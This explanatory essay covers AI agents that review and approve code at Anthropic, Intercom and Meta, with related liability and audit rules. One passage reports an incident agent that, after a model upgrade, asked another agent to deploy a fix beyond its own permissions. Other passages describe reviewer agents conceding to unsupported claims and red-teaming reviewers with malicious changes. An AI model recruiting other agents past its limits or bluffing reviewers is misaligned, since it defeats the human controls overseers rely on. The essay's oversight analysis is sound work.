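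An automated adversarial check could do part of that work. A company could give an attacking agent the same machine and files as its coding agent and ask it to delete a dummy database in the production account. The attacker would need close supervision, since any credential it finds may also work on real data. If the attacker succeeds, the company has found a route like the one at PocketOS before losing anything. If it fails, the result applies only to the files and credentials on the machine that day, so the company would need to repeat the test whenever either changes.

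## Reviewer agents and approval by risk: Anthropic and Intercom

A company that lets changes reach production only through pull requests still has to decide who approves each one. By August 2026, Anthropic and Intercom, which makes customer-service software, both let agents approve some changes and required a person to approve the rest. Whether this is safe depends on how well the agents find faults and how well the company can tell which changes to leave to them.

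### How reviewer agents work

A reviewer agent reads a proposed change and reports the faults it finds. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a product in which several agents examine a pull request and the surrounding code at the same time. Each looks for a different kind of fault, such as a security hole or a mishandled edge case. A verification step then checks each suspected fault against what the code does and discards any it doesn't confirm. The product removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one beside the relevant line. It labels each finding as important, a "nit" (a minor issue) or a bug that predates the change.

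For example, one agent might suspect that the refund code, which compared each request only with the original payment, ignores earlier refunds. The verification step would have to trace two refunds of 60 on a payment of 100 through the code and confirm that nothing rejects the second. If another function already checks the total, the suspicion is wrong and no engineer has to deal with it.

Unverified findings can waste a lot of time because they often sound convincing. An engineer at Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, describes a review bot that reported a "high-severity race condition" in a cache, meaning two operations could interfere with each other. A colleague who knew the code replied that the cache stored only directory names, so the fault couldn't occur. Without that colleague, the team might have added protection it didn't need. Users of Anthropic's product can require more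 evidence, such as a file and line citation for every claim about the code's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced the product in March, reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This probably understates the errors, since an engineer can ignore a bad finding without marking it. The announcement also describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it on their own.

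A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. At the $15,000 a month that Roy assumed for an engineer, $20 pays for about 13 minutes of work, so the agents are good value only if they replace a careful reading rather than a glance. Reviewing again after every new edit multiplies the cost.

By default, the product never blocks a merge. If a review crashes or the company has reached its monthly spending limit, the change can be merged without the product's review. This does little harm while a person also reads the code. A company that stops human review has to make its pipeline require a completed automated review, because a lack of reported faults could also mean that the review was never completed.

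### Having a second agent challenge the reviewer

A reviewer's findings might improve if another agent challenged them. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested this with three agents. The main agent writes the code and a reviewer looks for faults. A critic then checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, during which no agent may edit the code. Once they settle on a review, the main agent revises the code and the process starts again. It ends when the critic immediately agrees with a review that lists no faults.

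They compared this with simpler arrangements and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their verdicts. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind current models. The table gives results on 105 programming problems (LiveCodeBench), 100 real pull requests (SWE-PRBench) and 500 reported bugs in open-source projects (SWE-bench Verified). Not every method suited every test, and the researchers ran only three methods on SWE-bench Verified because each full run took an estimated 300 hours or more.

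| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Agreement with human reviewers (F1) | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Agent reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 0.457 (0.533 with revised prompts) | 75.2% |

On the programming problems, one or two ordinary reviewers were no better than none. Adding the critic raised the score to 87%, but that is only about five problems ahead of MARS.

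On the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review fixed 376 and the agent without a review fixed 358, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. If the two runs had used separate sets of 500 bugs, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Using the same bugs for both makes the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't report how many bugs each method fixed that the other didn't, so we can't calculate how much more precise. Adversarial Review also used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The researchers didn't test whether the single agent would have done as well with that many tokens, for example by making several attempts.

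A company deciding whether to let agents approve changes needs to know whether the reviewer would stop a bad change that someone else wrote. SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure this, because there the reviewer helps the main agent fix a bug. The test on real pull requests comes closer. Its F1 score rewards a reviewer for making the comments that human reviewers made and penalises it for others, so a reviewer gets no credit for finding a bug the humans missed.

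Adversarial Review initially did worst on that test. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. They revised the prompts so that the critic had to cite code or admit that it couldn't, and the reviewer had to cite code when answering a concern. The score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, but they had found the problem by studying failures on the same 100 pull requests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

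Arguing can also make code worse. In another case, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent added code to handle it and failed the hidden tests, which the agent without a reviewer had passed. Anthropic has had a similar problem. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider the approach, according to paddo's *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026).

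All of that team's reviewers are Claude, so they may share blind spots. The blogger paddo also has models from other companies review code, and searched five weeks of logs for cases where they reviewed a change after Claude had. Of 51 such reviews, 29 found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. In one case, two of the other models independently found that the software counted a refund twice after the payment provider Stripe timed out.

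These figures are rough. The serious bugs came from about ten changes, and some may have entered the code after Claude's review. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the same bugs, but there are no figures for that. Still, adding one review by another company's model costs little, and a team can measure whether it helps on its own code. The team should verify the findings, since about a quarter of those in paddo's logs were wrong.

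### Anthropic's rules for its own code

By August 2026, Claude was writing about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. That month, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, deputy chief information security officer Jason Clinton described how the company checks that code. He wrote that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

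To keep up with this volume, Anthropic sorts its code into risk tiers by how much harm an error could do, and each tier gets a set level of checking. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Clinton reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", while agents can approve and merge other changes. The online shop might let agents approve edits to product descriptions but require a person to approve changes to the refund and login code.

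Several narrow reviewers examine each pull request, and they can look up past incidents. For each finding, they have to write an argument, with evidence, that it is valid. Clinton claims that narrow reviewers don't share blind spots, which is too strong if they all use the same model. Conventional tools also scan the code for known security faults.

Anthropic logs every automatic approval with the agent's reasons, and people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. For example, suppose agents at the shop approve 10,000 changes a month, and 50 of those contain a fault that a careful reader would notice. If engineers have time to read 200 changes and pick them at random, they should find about one fault. Suppose also that 1,000 of the changes affect payments or accounts, and that these contain 30 of the 50 faults. If the engineers read 150 of these and 50 of the other 9,000, they should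 find four or five.

To estimate the total number of faults, the shop has to correct for the weighting:

estimated faults = N₁ × (f₁ / n₁) + N₂ × (f₂ / n₂)

For each group, N is the number of changes, n is how many the engineers read and f is how many faults they find. If they find four faults in the risky group and none in the other, the estimate is 1,000 × 4 / 150, or about 27. That misses the 20 faults in the group that seemed safe. Having found no faults in the 50 changes they read from that group, the engineers can conclude only that fewer than about 6% of its changes are faulty, by the 3/n rule for runs without a failure. That could still be up to about 540 changes.

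So a weighted sample finds more faults but provides little information about the changes that the company considers safe, where it relies on agents most. To show that fewer than 0.5% of those changes are faulty, the engineers would have to read about 600 of them and find no faults. Clinton doesn't give the size of Anthropic's sample or say how often people disagreed with the agents.

During a trial period that Clinton calls shadow mode, new reviewer agents post comments for a person to approve. The trial needs to include changes known to be bad, because agreement with people isn't enough to justify trust. If 5 in 100 changes are faulty, an agent that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time. A determined author can mislead reviewer agents, so Anthropic's team also uses the trial to try to get malicious changes past them.

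Another set of tests covers invariants, rules that must hold whatever else the software does. Clinton's example is "user A can never read user B's data". The shop could test this by creating two customers, logging in as one and checking that every request for the other's orders, invoices and addresses fails. Nobody has to understand a change to run this test on it. At Anthropic, the invariant tests can also trigger further manual review. But the test covers only the requests it makes. In another bug from paddo's logs, a user could read someone else's files by encoding the slashes in a file path. A test that used only ordinary file paths would have missed it.

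### What Anthropic's figures measure

Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and attributes the rise to growing confidence in the findings once agents had to prove them. The March announcement gives the same figures for pull requests before and after the introduction of Code Review, so the rise had already happened by then.

Either way, the figure counts pull requests with comments, not bugs found or failures prevented. It could rise because the reviewer is more thorough, the code has more faults or the pull requests are larger. In the March announcement, 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines had findings, compared with 31% of those with fewer than 50. The increase still suggests that people had barely been reviewing many of the changes.

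Clinton's other figure bears more directly on safety. Anthropic judged that its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That would be a real improvement, since the checks in place at the time missed all of those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have reached customers. The estimate may also be too high, because the reviewers can look up past incidents and could have found the answers there unless the team hid the relevant records. Clinton doesn't give the number of incidents or say how many false alarms the same checks would have raised.

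Anthropic sells these tools, so it benefits when other companies trust agents to review code. But it also has more experience with them than almost anyone, and Clinton reports a failure as well as successes.

### When one agent asked another to deploy a fix

The failure involved an agent that responds to incidents. When an alert goes off, it reads the production logs, looks for the cause, and writes a report and sometimes the code for a fix. It can't deploy the fix because its account only has permission to write documents, post in company channels and read production logs.

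After a model upgrade, the agent went on Slack unprompted and asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change, as Anthropic had intended.

The first agent didn't exceed its permissions, since it was allowed to post messages. Applying least privilege to each agent separately is therefore not enough, because an agent can also get other agents to do things its own permissions don't allow. Clinton advises considering an agent's access to other agents when setting its limits.

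The gate worked because it applied to the fix no matter who had asked for it. If the fix had fallen in a tier where agents approve changes, there might have been no person at that point to stop it. A company that widens automatic approval should check which safeguards depend on a person seeing the change. Agents at Anthropic now routinely communicate over Slack, and the company logs their messages.

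### From comments to approvals at Anthropic

In its March announcement, Anthropic said that Code Review wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Clinton was less clear in August, saying that engineers own the final approval but also describing code that Claude reviews and merges.

The Claude Code team gave a more exact account in October. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, explains that a classifier reads each change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. According to paddo, these include the files for billing, automatic updates and the pipeline itself, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

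Anthropic has other checks besides this decision. Claude runs the tests before opening a pull request, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation. Unresolved findings from the code or security review block the merge, which they don't do under the product's default settings. After the merge, Anthropic's employees try the change before customers get it. The team aims for most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without more incidents or more changes that have to be undone.

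The volume of code explains the pressure to do this. Changes to Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Reading 30,000 changes at five minutes each would take more than 300 people eight hours.

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Customers may therefore have seen at least as many faults as before. The share can also fall because engineers split their work into smaller pull requests or switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code. Wang and colleagues also track the incident rate, a better measure of harm, but give no figures for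 it.

On 23 November, Anthropic offered customers automatic approval in beta. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three parts. Code Review looks for faults. PR Steward repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts with others' edits and responds to comments, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals then applies a policy written by the team, and can either approve routine changes itself or require a person's approval. The main change, which Pogorelec (2026) puts in the headline *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, is that Claude can now both write a fix and decide whether it is good enough.

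The policy is a file in the same repository as the code. For the shop, it might let Claude approve changes to help pages if the review finds nothing important, and require a person to approve anything involving refunds. As with any policy as code, agents shouldn't be able to change this file without a person's approval. Nor should they be able to change the reviewer agents' instructions, which can exclude certain files from review.

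An Anthropic training course doesn't go this far. It tells customers who use AI reviewers to make their repositories require approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for the files. The code owner's job is then to judge whether the change does what was planned and whether the risk is acceptable.

### Intercom's automatic approvals

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents do most of the work on over 93% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases, and that just over 19% are merged without a human reviewer. Separate agents check whether a pull request's description is clear, whether the code matches it, and whether the change is safe, logically correct and consistent with the company's practices.

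They also trace how a change affects other code. In a trial on old pull requests, the system objected to a one-line text edit. Engineers assumed the objection was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code, which a reviewer who looked only at the diff could not have noticed.

Intercom's main published rule on which changes qualify is that the agent won't approve any that are too large, complex or broad. The author has to split those up. Any engineer can still ask for a human review, and whoever ships a change must watch it in production. Intercom doesn't say what size is too large, or whether changes to payments or logins can qualify. Size is a poor substitute for a risk tier, since a one-line change would have broken authentication at Anthropic.

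Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them. By the 3/n rule, this is consistent with a revert rate of up to about 3%. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 pull requests reached production without human review, but Intercom doesn't give a revert rate for them.

Intercom does give revert rates by who wrote the code. In server code, the rates were 0.53% for AI-written code and 5.39% for human-written code. In customer-facing code, they were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents these figures as evidence for its automated approvals, but most of the AI-written code probably had a human reviewer. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and only 19% get automatic approval, then people approved at least 74 of every 93 agent-driven ones, or about 80%. If people keep the hardest changes for themselves, the comparison is also between different kinds of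 work.

Downtime from breaking code changes reportedly fell by 35% while deployments doubled, which would mean that downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds (0.65 / 2 = 0.325). These figures cover a nine-month effort to double the productivity of the whole research and development organisation, and automatic approval was only one part of it. Clinton cites the same figures right after Intercom's 19%, which makes it look as if automatic approval caused the improvement.

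Several other things could have reduced downtime. Intercom's *The safety of speed* describes a staggered rollout that replaces old processes gradually and gets new code to most servers within six minutes. Fast deployment also speeds up repairs, so each fault causes less downtime even if faults are just as common. The figures show that Intercom could introduce automatic approval without an overall rise in this kind of downtime, but not what downtime would have been if people had approved the same changes.

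Smaller pull requests complicate the comparison further. Fin's *2×*, Intercom's account of the productivity effort, says the company measures output partly by the number of merged pull requests. An agent that makes authors divide their work raises this number even if the total work stays the same. Smaller changes are also easier to check and undo, so the size limit may have improved safety regardless of who approved the changes.

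### Whether low-risk changes are safer because agents approve them

Meta publishes much more detailed rules for which changes qualify. Its system, RADAR, scores the risk of every change with a model that predicts production incidents. According to Adams and colleagues, a human-written change must normally be among the safest 5% to qualify, while an agent's change must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a trusted source. The limits are looser for agents because their changes come from prewritten prompts for routine jobs, such as removing unused code. These changes can merge without a person only if their prompt has caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and Meta limits how many changes from each prompt can merge per day.

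A language model then reads the change. Its confidence that every part belongs to a safe category must be at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that affects financial reporting, and changes that need an additional review. It also blocks prompts with "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the tests without human oversight. After approval, an agent's change waits for a set time so that a person can still reject it.

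RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by May 2026. Changes that it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of others and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show RADAR caused the lower rates, because it selects changes that are unlikely to do harm anyway.

Their own example shows how large the effect of selection can be. When the risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes, it catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes have 6 times the average incident rate (0.6 / 0.1), and the rest have 0.44 times the average (0.4 / 0.9). Before any review, flagged changes are therefore about 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as unflagged ones. RADAR's other exclusions could widen the gap, so much of the fiftyfold difference may come from choosing safe changes. That is still useful to a company, because the risk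 score can identify changes for which human review prevents few incidents.

To learn whether agents are as good as people at approving these changes, a company could randomly send half of those that qualify for automatic approval to a human reviewer, so that both groups contain the same mix of work. If the true revert rates were 0.5% in one group and 1% in the other, the company would need about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of its first four weeks, Intercom would need about a year and a half, although it has expanded automatic approval since then. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day and approves about 60% of those eligible, so Meta could probably collect enough within a few days, though it would then have to wait to see which changes fail. A difference in serious incidents would take far longer to detect because such incidents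 are much rarer than reverts.

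## Responsibility, understanding and audit when no person reads the change

Even if a trial like that showed that agents catch as many faults as human reviewers, companies would still have reasons to hesitate, because reviewers do more than find faults. They also share responsibility for the change, leave a record that an auditor can inspect, and learn how the system works.

### Who answers for software that nobody has read

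The Stanford Law School essay on StrongDM's unreviewed code is mostly about what happens when such code fails. If an agent makes a subtle error in access-control software and an intruder gets in, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the software factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. According to the essay, product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties make no provision for software that no person has reviewed.

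Product liability generally depends on whether a product was defective, so a seller usually can't escape it by showing that nobody inspected the product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a business whose files were stolen depends mainly on its contract with the seller.

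The essay's criticism of those contracts is stronger. Vendors usually supply software "as is" and limit their liability if it fails. They adopted these terms when people wrote and checked the code, but the terms now leave customers with the risk of code that nobody has read. A vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its satisfaction scores, the range of its test scenarios or the accuracy of its digital twins. According to the essay, vendors are unlikely to do this soon, because insurers have no category for pricing the risk and investors would see the warranty as taking on liability voluntarily.

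Disclosure is also difficult. A vendor could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against imitation services, and that its score exceeded a threshold, but the customer would have no standard for judging whether that score was high enough. The customer would learn more by asking who wrote the hidden scenarios and how often the judging model passes runs that people consider failures.

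The usual reply to the objection about responsibility is that a person can answer for a change without reading its code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) no longer advises reading every generated line, but still wants a person to own each decision to ship. The Claude Code team has a similar principle, which Wang and colleagues express as "You land it, you own it" ("land" means merge).

At the online shop, one person could approve the written refund rules, confirm that the checks cover them and decide when to release the code. If the shop then refunded a delivery fee twice, that person would have to explain whether a rule was missing, a check had failed or they had ignored a warning. Managers already answer for their teams' code in this way.

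Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, objects to treating responsibility as a formality. People examine a change more carefully when they know they will answer for it, whereas an agent faces no consequences for approving a bad one. This is a good argument for naming an owner, but it doesn't require the owner to read the code. Naming an owner is still a formality if that person has to release 200 changes a day and can't stop any of them, so the owner needs enough time to examine the evidence and the authority to refuse a release.

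### What the audit rules require

Some companies must also prove to outsiders that they control their changes. Businesses that handle payment cards have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). It requires them to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release, and it explicitly allows the review to be manual, automated or both.

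If a company chooses manual review, the reviewer must also be someone other than the author and know secure coding practices, and management must approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review can therefore involve three people, while the rule on automated review doesn't specify any.

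However, a company also needs "documented change approval by authorized parties" for every production change, according to the copy of the requirement in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*. The wording doesn't specify whether an authorised party must be a person, but the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* (Jamieson, 2025) advises against letting AI systems give management-level approval, because they can't accept responsibility. It also advises against fully automating the process from writing software to deploying it.

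The principles do allow an AI system to inform a person's decision and to act once the person has approved. In their example of installing patches, the person can approve each system individually or all of them at once, depending on the risk. The shop might argue that a manager who signs a policy for low-risk changes has given blanket approval. That seems reasonable for edits to help pages but much harder to defend for refund code. The principles are guidance rather than requirements, so the shop should ask its assessor before relying on this argument. The wording may also change, since the PCI Security Standards Council says it invited comments on the standard in June and July 2026.

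PCI DSS also requires separation of duties, partly to prevent fraud, because two people would then have to collude to hide something. Agents can undermine this. Suppose an engineer wants to send customers' refunds to their own card, and has one agent write the code and another review it. If the engineer can edit the reviewing agent's instructions, they control both the code and its review. Someone else should therefore control those instructions, the choice of model and the rules for merging. When a company uses manual review, it should treat an engineer who asks an agent for code as the author and have another person review it.

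To check compliance, PCI assessors read the company's procedures, interview staff and trace recent changes back to their records. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, they may test a sample, chosen without the company's influence, but should test everything if an automated process can do so quickly. A script could check that each of the shop's 10,000 monthly changes has a completed review, test results and an approval from someone entitled to give it. The Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows AI to help analyse this evidence but not to act as the assessor.

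Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. Article 17 of supplementary regulation 2024/1774 requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. It refers to functions rather than individuals and doesn't specify whether software may give the approval. Article 16 requires source code reviews that include static testing (analysing the code) and dynamic testing (running it), and tools can do both. But a firm's management body keeps ultimate responsibility for the risks from its systems, so the firm can't pass that responsibility to an agent.

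DORA has no equivalent of PCI's testing procedures. A supervisor would probably want to see the written procedure, each change's purpose, test results and rollback plan, and evidence that the approval was independent. A firm would struggle to show that a reviewer agent was independent if the development team had configured it, and would have a better case if a separate risk team controlled the agent and its approval policy. In an emergency, a firm can approve a change after making it, so an agent could repair a live system at night if the firm's emergency procedure allowed it and the approval followed.

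In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. Auditors of larger companies also give their own opinion on those controls. If the shop were listed, its refund code would matter because refunds reduce reported revenue. Most companies use the COSO framework for the assessment. Under COSO, managers should separate incompatible duties or, where that isn't practical, use alternative controls. For software, separation usually means that nobody can write and deploy a change alone. The act itself doesn't mention separation of duties or code review.

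These rules don't rule out automated approval either, but an auditor will test whatever control the company has described. If the company has described a control in which a second engineer approves every change, a single merge without that approval is an exception. If it has described an automated gate, the auditor will examine the gate's settings, find out who can change them, and check that the gate blocks changes that should fail. Under the US standard for auditing internal controls, asking the staff is not enough evidence that a control works.

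The same auditing standard lets auditors do less repeat testing of fully automated controls, because a program that works correctly should keep doing so until someone changes it. That reasoning applies to a rule that blocks any merge with a failing test, but not to a reviewer agent, which may judge the same change differently on two runs. An auditor would need to sample the agent's decisions and have a person repeat them, and should treat a model upgrade as a new control. A company that logs and samples its automatic approvals, as Anthropic does, would already have much of this evidence.

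### What a team learns by reading changes

Osmani notes that when people wrote and reviewed all the code, teams learned how their system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Allspaw adds that a review is a conversation in which both people learn, so an agent's summary can't fully replace it. The reviewer finds out why the author chose an approach, and the author discovers which parts are hard to follow. An experienced engineer's failure to understand a change is also a useful finding that an agent can't provide.

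In his reply to Monperrus's argument for dropping mandatory human review, Allspaw accuses Monperrus of splitting a reviewer's work into separate functions, showing that an agent can do each one, and concluding that the reviewer is unnecessary. This leaves out how people combine what they know. A reviewer may remember that the service failed last Tuesday, that another team is about to retire an interface, or that the legal department has forbidden logging a certain field. They may also question whether the company needs the change.

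Some of these advantages are shrinking. Reviewer agents at Anthropic can look up past incidents, and Intercom's system detected that a change conflicted with a rule outside the edited file. But knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to replace.

That knowledge is most valuable in an outage that the checks didn't cover. Suppose the shop's payment provider starts sending every confirmation twice, and at 2 a.m. the shop begins issuing duplicate refunds. An engineer wants to stop the queue that processes refunds. A colleague who reviewed last month's changes remembers that new payments now go through the same queue, so stopping it would also close the checkout. Without that colleague, the engineer has to work this out from the code and logs while the shop loses money.

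Suppose any given engineer is reachable at night half the time. If both the author and the reviewer know the code, the chance of reaching at least one of them is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If an agent wrote the code and one person reviewed it, the chance is 50%. If nobody read it, the chance is zero. The Stanford Law School essay's greatest concern about software factories is that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, even though agents may write better code than people.

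During an outage, an agent can read the code and explain it within minutes, probably faster than a tired colleague. But someone still has to decide whether to trust the explanation, and the agent may be unavailable if the outage affects the network or cloud provider it depends on. A team can prepare by practising outages with and without agents, and by asking engineers to regularly study the most important parts of the system. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that teams may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. If a company values review mainly for teaching, a monthly session on the refund system may teach more than hurried approvals of hundreds of small edits.

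Researchers have measured some loss of knowledge among people who write code with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students completed programming tasks with AI help and 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The AI group spent about half as long on one task, which may explain part of the difference. The tests also measured whether students remembered a line, not whether they understood the program.

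Results on learning are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional engineers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster. But in a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took supervised tests without AI, and those who had previously had access to an assistant scored higher. Most of the gain remained a week later. In both experiments, people who asked AI for explanations retained more than those who had it do the work. The participants chose how to use the AI, though, so this difference may exist because more motivated people asked for more explanations.

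Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to teams for elite contests.

These studies are about people who write code or practise skills. They don't compare teams that review code with teams that have stopped, or measure how long either takes to repair an outage. They make it plausible that a team that delegates everything will understand less, but how much that would harm a company is still unknown. A company could measure this in outage drills by timing how long engineers take to find a planted fault in code that someone has read and in similar code that nobody has read.

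### What practitioners disagree about

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what software developers believe about these questions. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, collected 7,630 web articles and 31,079 Reddit threads. To avoid favouring one side, they paired each web search with its opposite. For example, they searched for how AI is changing code review and also for why code review has not fundamentally changed.

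A language model removed documents that weren't about code review. The researchers kept the remaining documents from 2025 and 2026, about 9,100, and drew a random sample of 3,100, with separate shares for articles and threads. Three AI coders labelled the claims in each document and attached an exact quotation to every label. One coder was neutral, one looked for ways AI might weaken review, and one looked for ways AI might strengthen it. Other agents merged similar labels, which left 4,838 labels from 2,669 documents.

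The researchers used these labels to build a causal theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. In its main chain, agents produce more code, which gives reviewers more to read. Reviewers then read less deeply, so they miss more faults and learn less about the system, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. Polished code speeds up this decline because reviewers relax when code looks professional, while scepticism slows it down.

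One of the theory's links is a problem for proposals to review specifications instead of code. It predicts that people who concentrate on intent and architecture will understand the code less well, even if they review carefully. For example, someone who knows every refund rule could still be unaware that refunds and payments share a queue.

Practitioners disagree most clearly about whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality, whether it improves or harms security, and whether formal review policies delay changes. Supporters of automated review point to defects that AI reviewers catch, including security faults that span several files. Critics reply that these reviewers create false confidence and miss serious problems, such as operations that interfere with each other under heavy load. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that delay depends on the policy, since requiring approval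 for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for important changes lets routine ones through quickly.

The theory is a set of hypotheses, and the study can't show how many practitioners hold each view. A Reddit thread counts as one document however many people take part, companies that sell review tools wrote some of the articles, and AI may have written others. The theory is mainly useful for explaining why two teams can disagree even when both report their experience accurately. One may have used AI to spend more time on difficult changes, while the other used it to approve everything faster.

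### Approval without real reading

If practitioners are right that heavier loads make reviewers read less deeply, requiring a person's approval may achieve little. Many companies still rely on it for their riskiest changes. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, recommend that people approve changes that affect security, architecture or production. Their list of critical actions includes merges, deployments, and changes to permissions or database structure. AI can prepare the review by explaining the change and pointing out risks. They base the recommendation on earlier research, their own experience and an exploratory case study of one company, and acknowledge that they haven't tested it.

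Monperrus argues that making people review everything agents write doesn't give meaningful assurance. The best evidence for this comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects. The researchers divided each person's reviews chronologically into ten stages. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first stage and 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

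In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved agents' pull requests less often than people's. By June, they approved agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often. Greater leniency toward all code doesn't alone explain this shift. Smaller changes don't explain it either, because the typical size of agents' pull requests had hardly changed.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to approving agents' code and inspected it less. But the agents also improved during 2025, and better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The study didn't measure code quality, so the drop in comments isn't enough to show that reviewers inspected the code less carefully. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

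In a separate analysis of open-source projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code that people wrote. This fall can be consistent with the earlier results, since a project can have more of its changes reviewed while each reviewer looks less closely. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if those developers count as independent reviewers, and less if they count as authors.

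An audit script can confirm that the right person approved all 10,000 of the shop's changes, but not that anyone read them. A complete record of approvals may even do harm if it leads managers to spend less on tests.

Still, the evidence on careless approval suggests giving people fewer decisions, and doesn't justify removing them from the riskiest ones. Mandl and Mandl's list is too broad because it includes every merge. If people approved only changes to permissions, database structure and payments, they might have time to examine each one. PCI DSS guidance likewise describes code review as tiring, and advises companies to keep each review small and watch reviewers' workloads. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by one person.

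A company can test whether its reviewers are really reading changes by occasionally giving them one with a planted fault. The pipeline must block that change even if they approve it. If the company plants serious faults in 20 changes over several months and reviewers approve 12 of those changes, they have missed 60% of the faults. The company can run its reviewer agents on the same 20 changes for comparison. If people do much better with a lighter workload, the company should ask them to approve fewer changes. If they miss most of the faults even with plenty of time, and the agents catch nearly all of them, human approval adds little protection against those faults.
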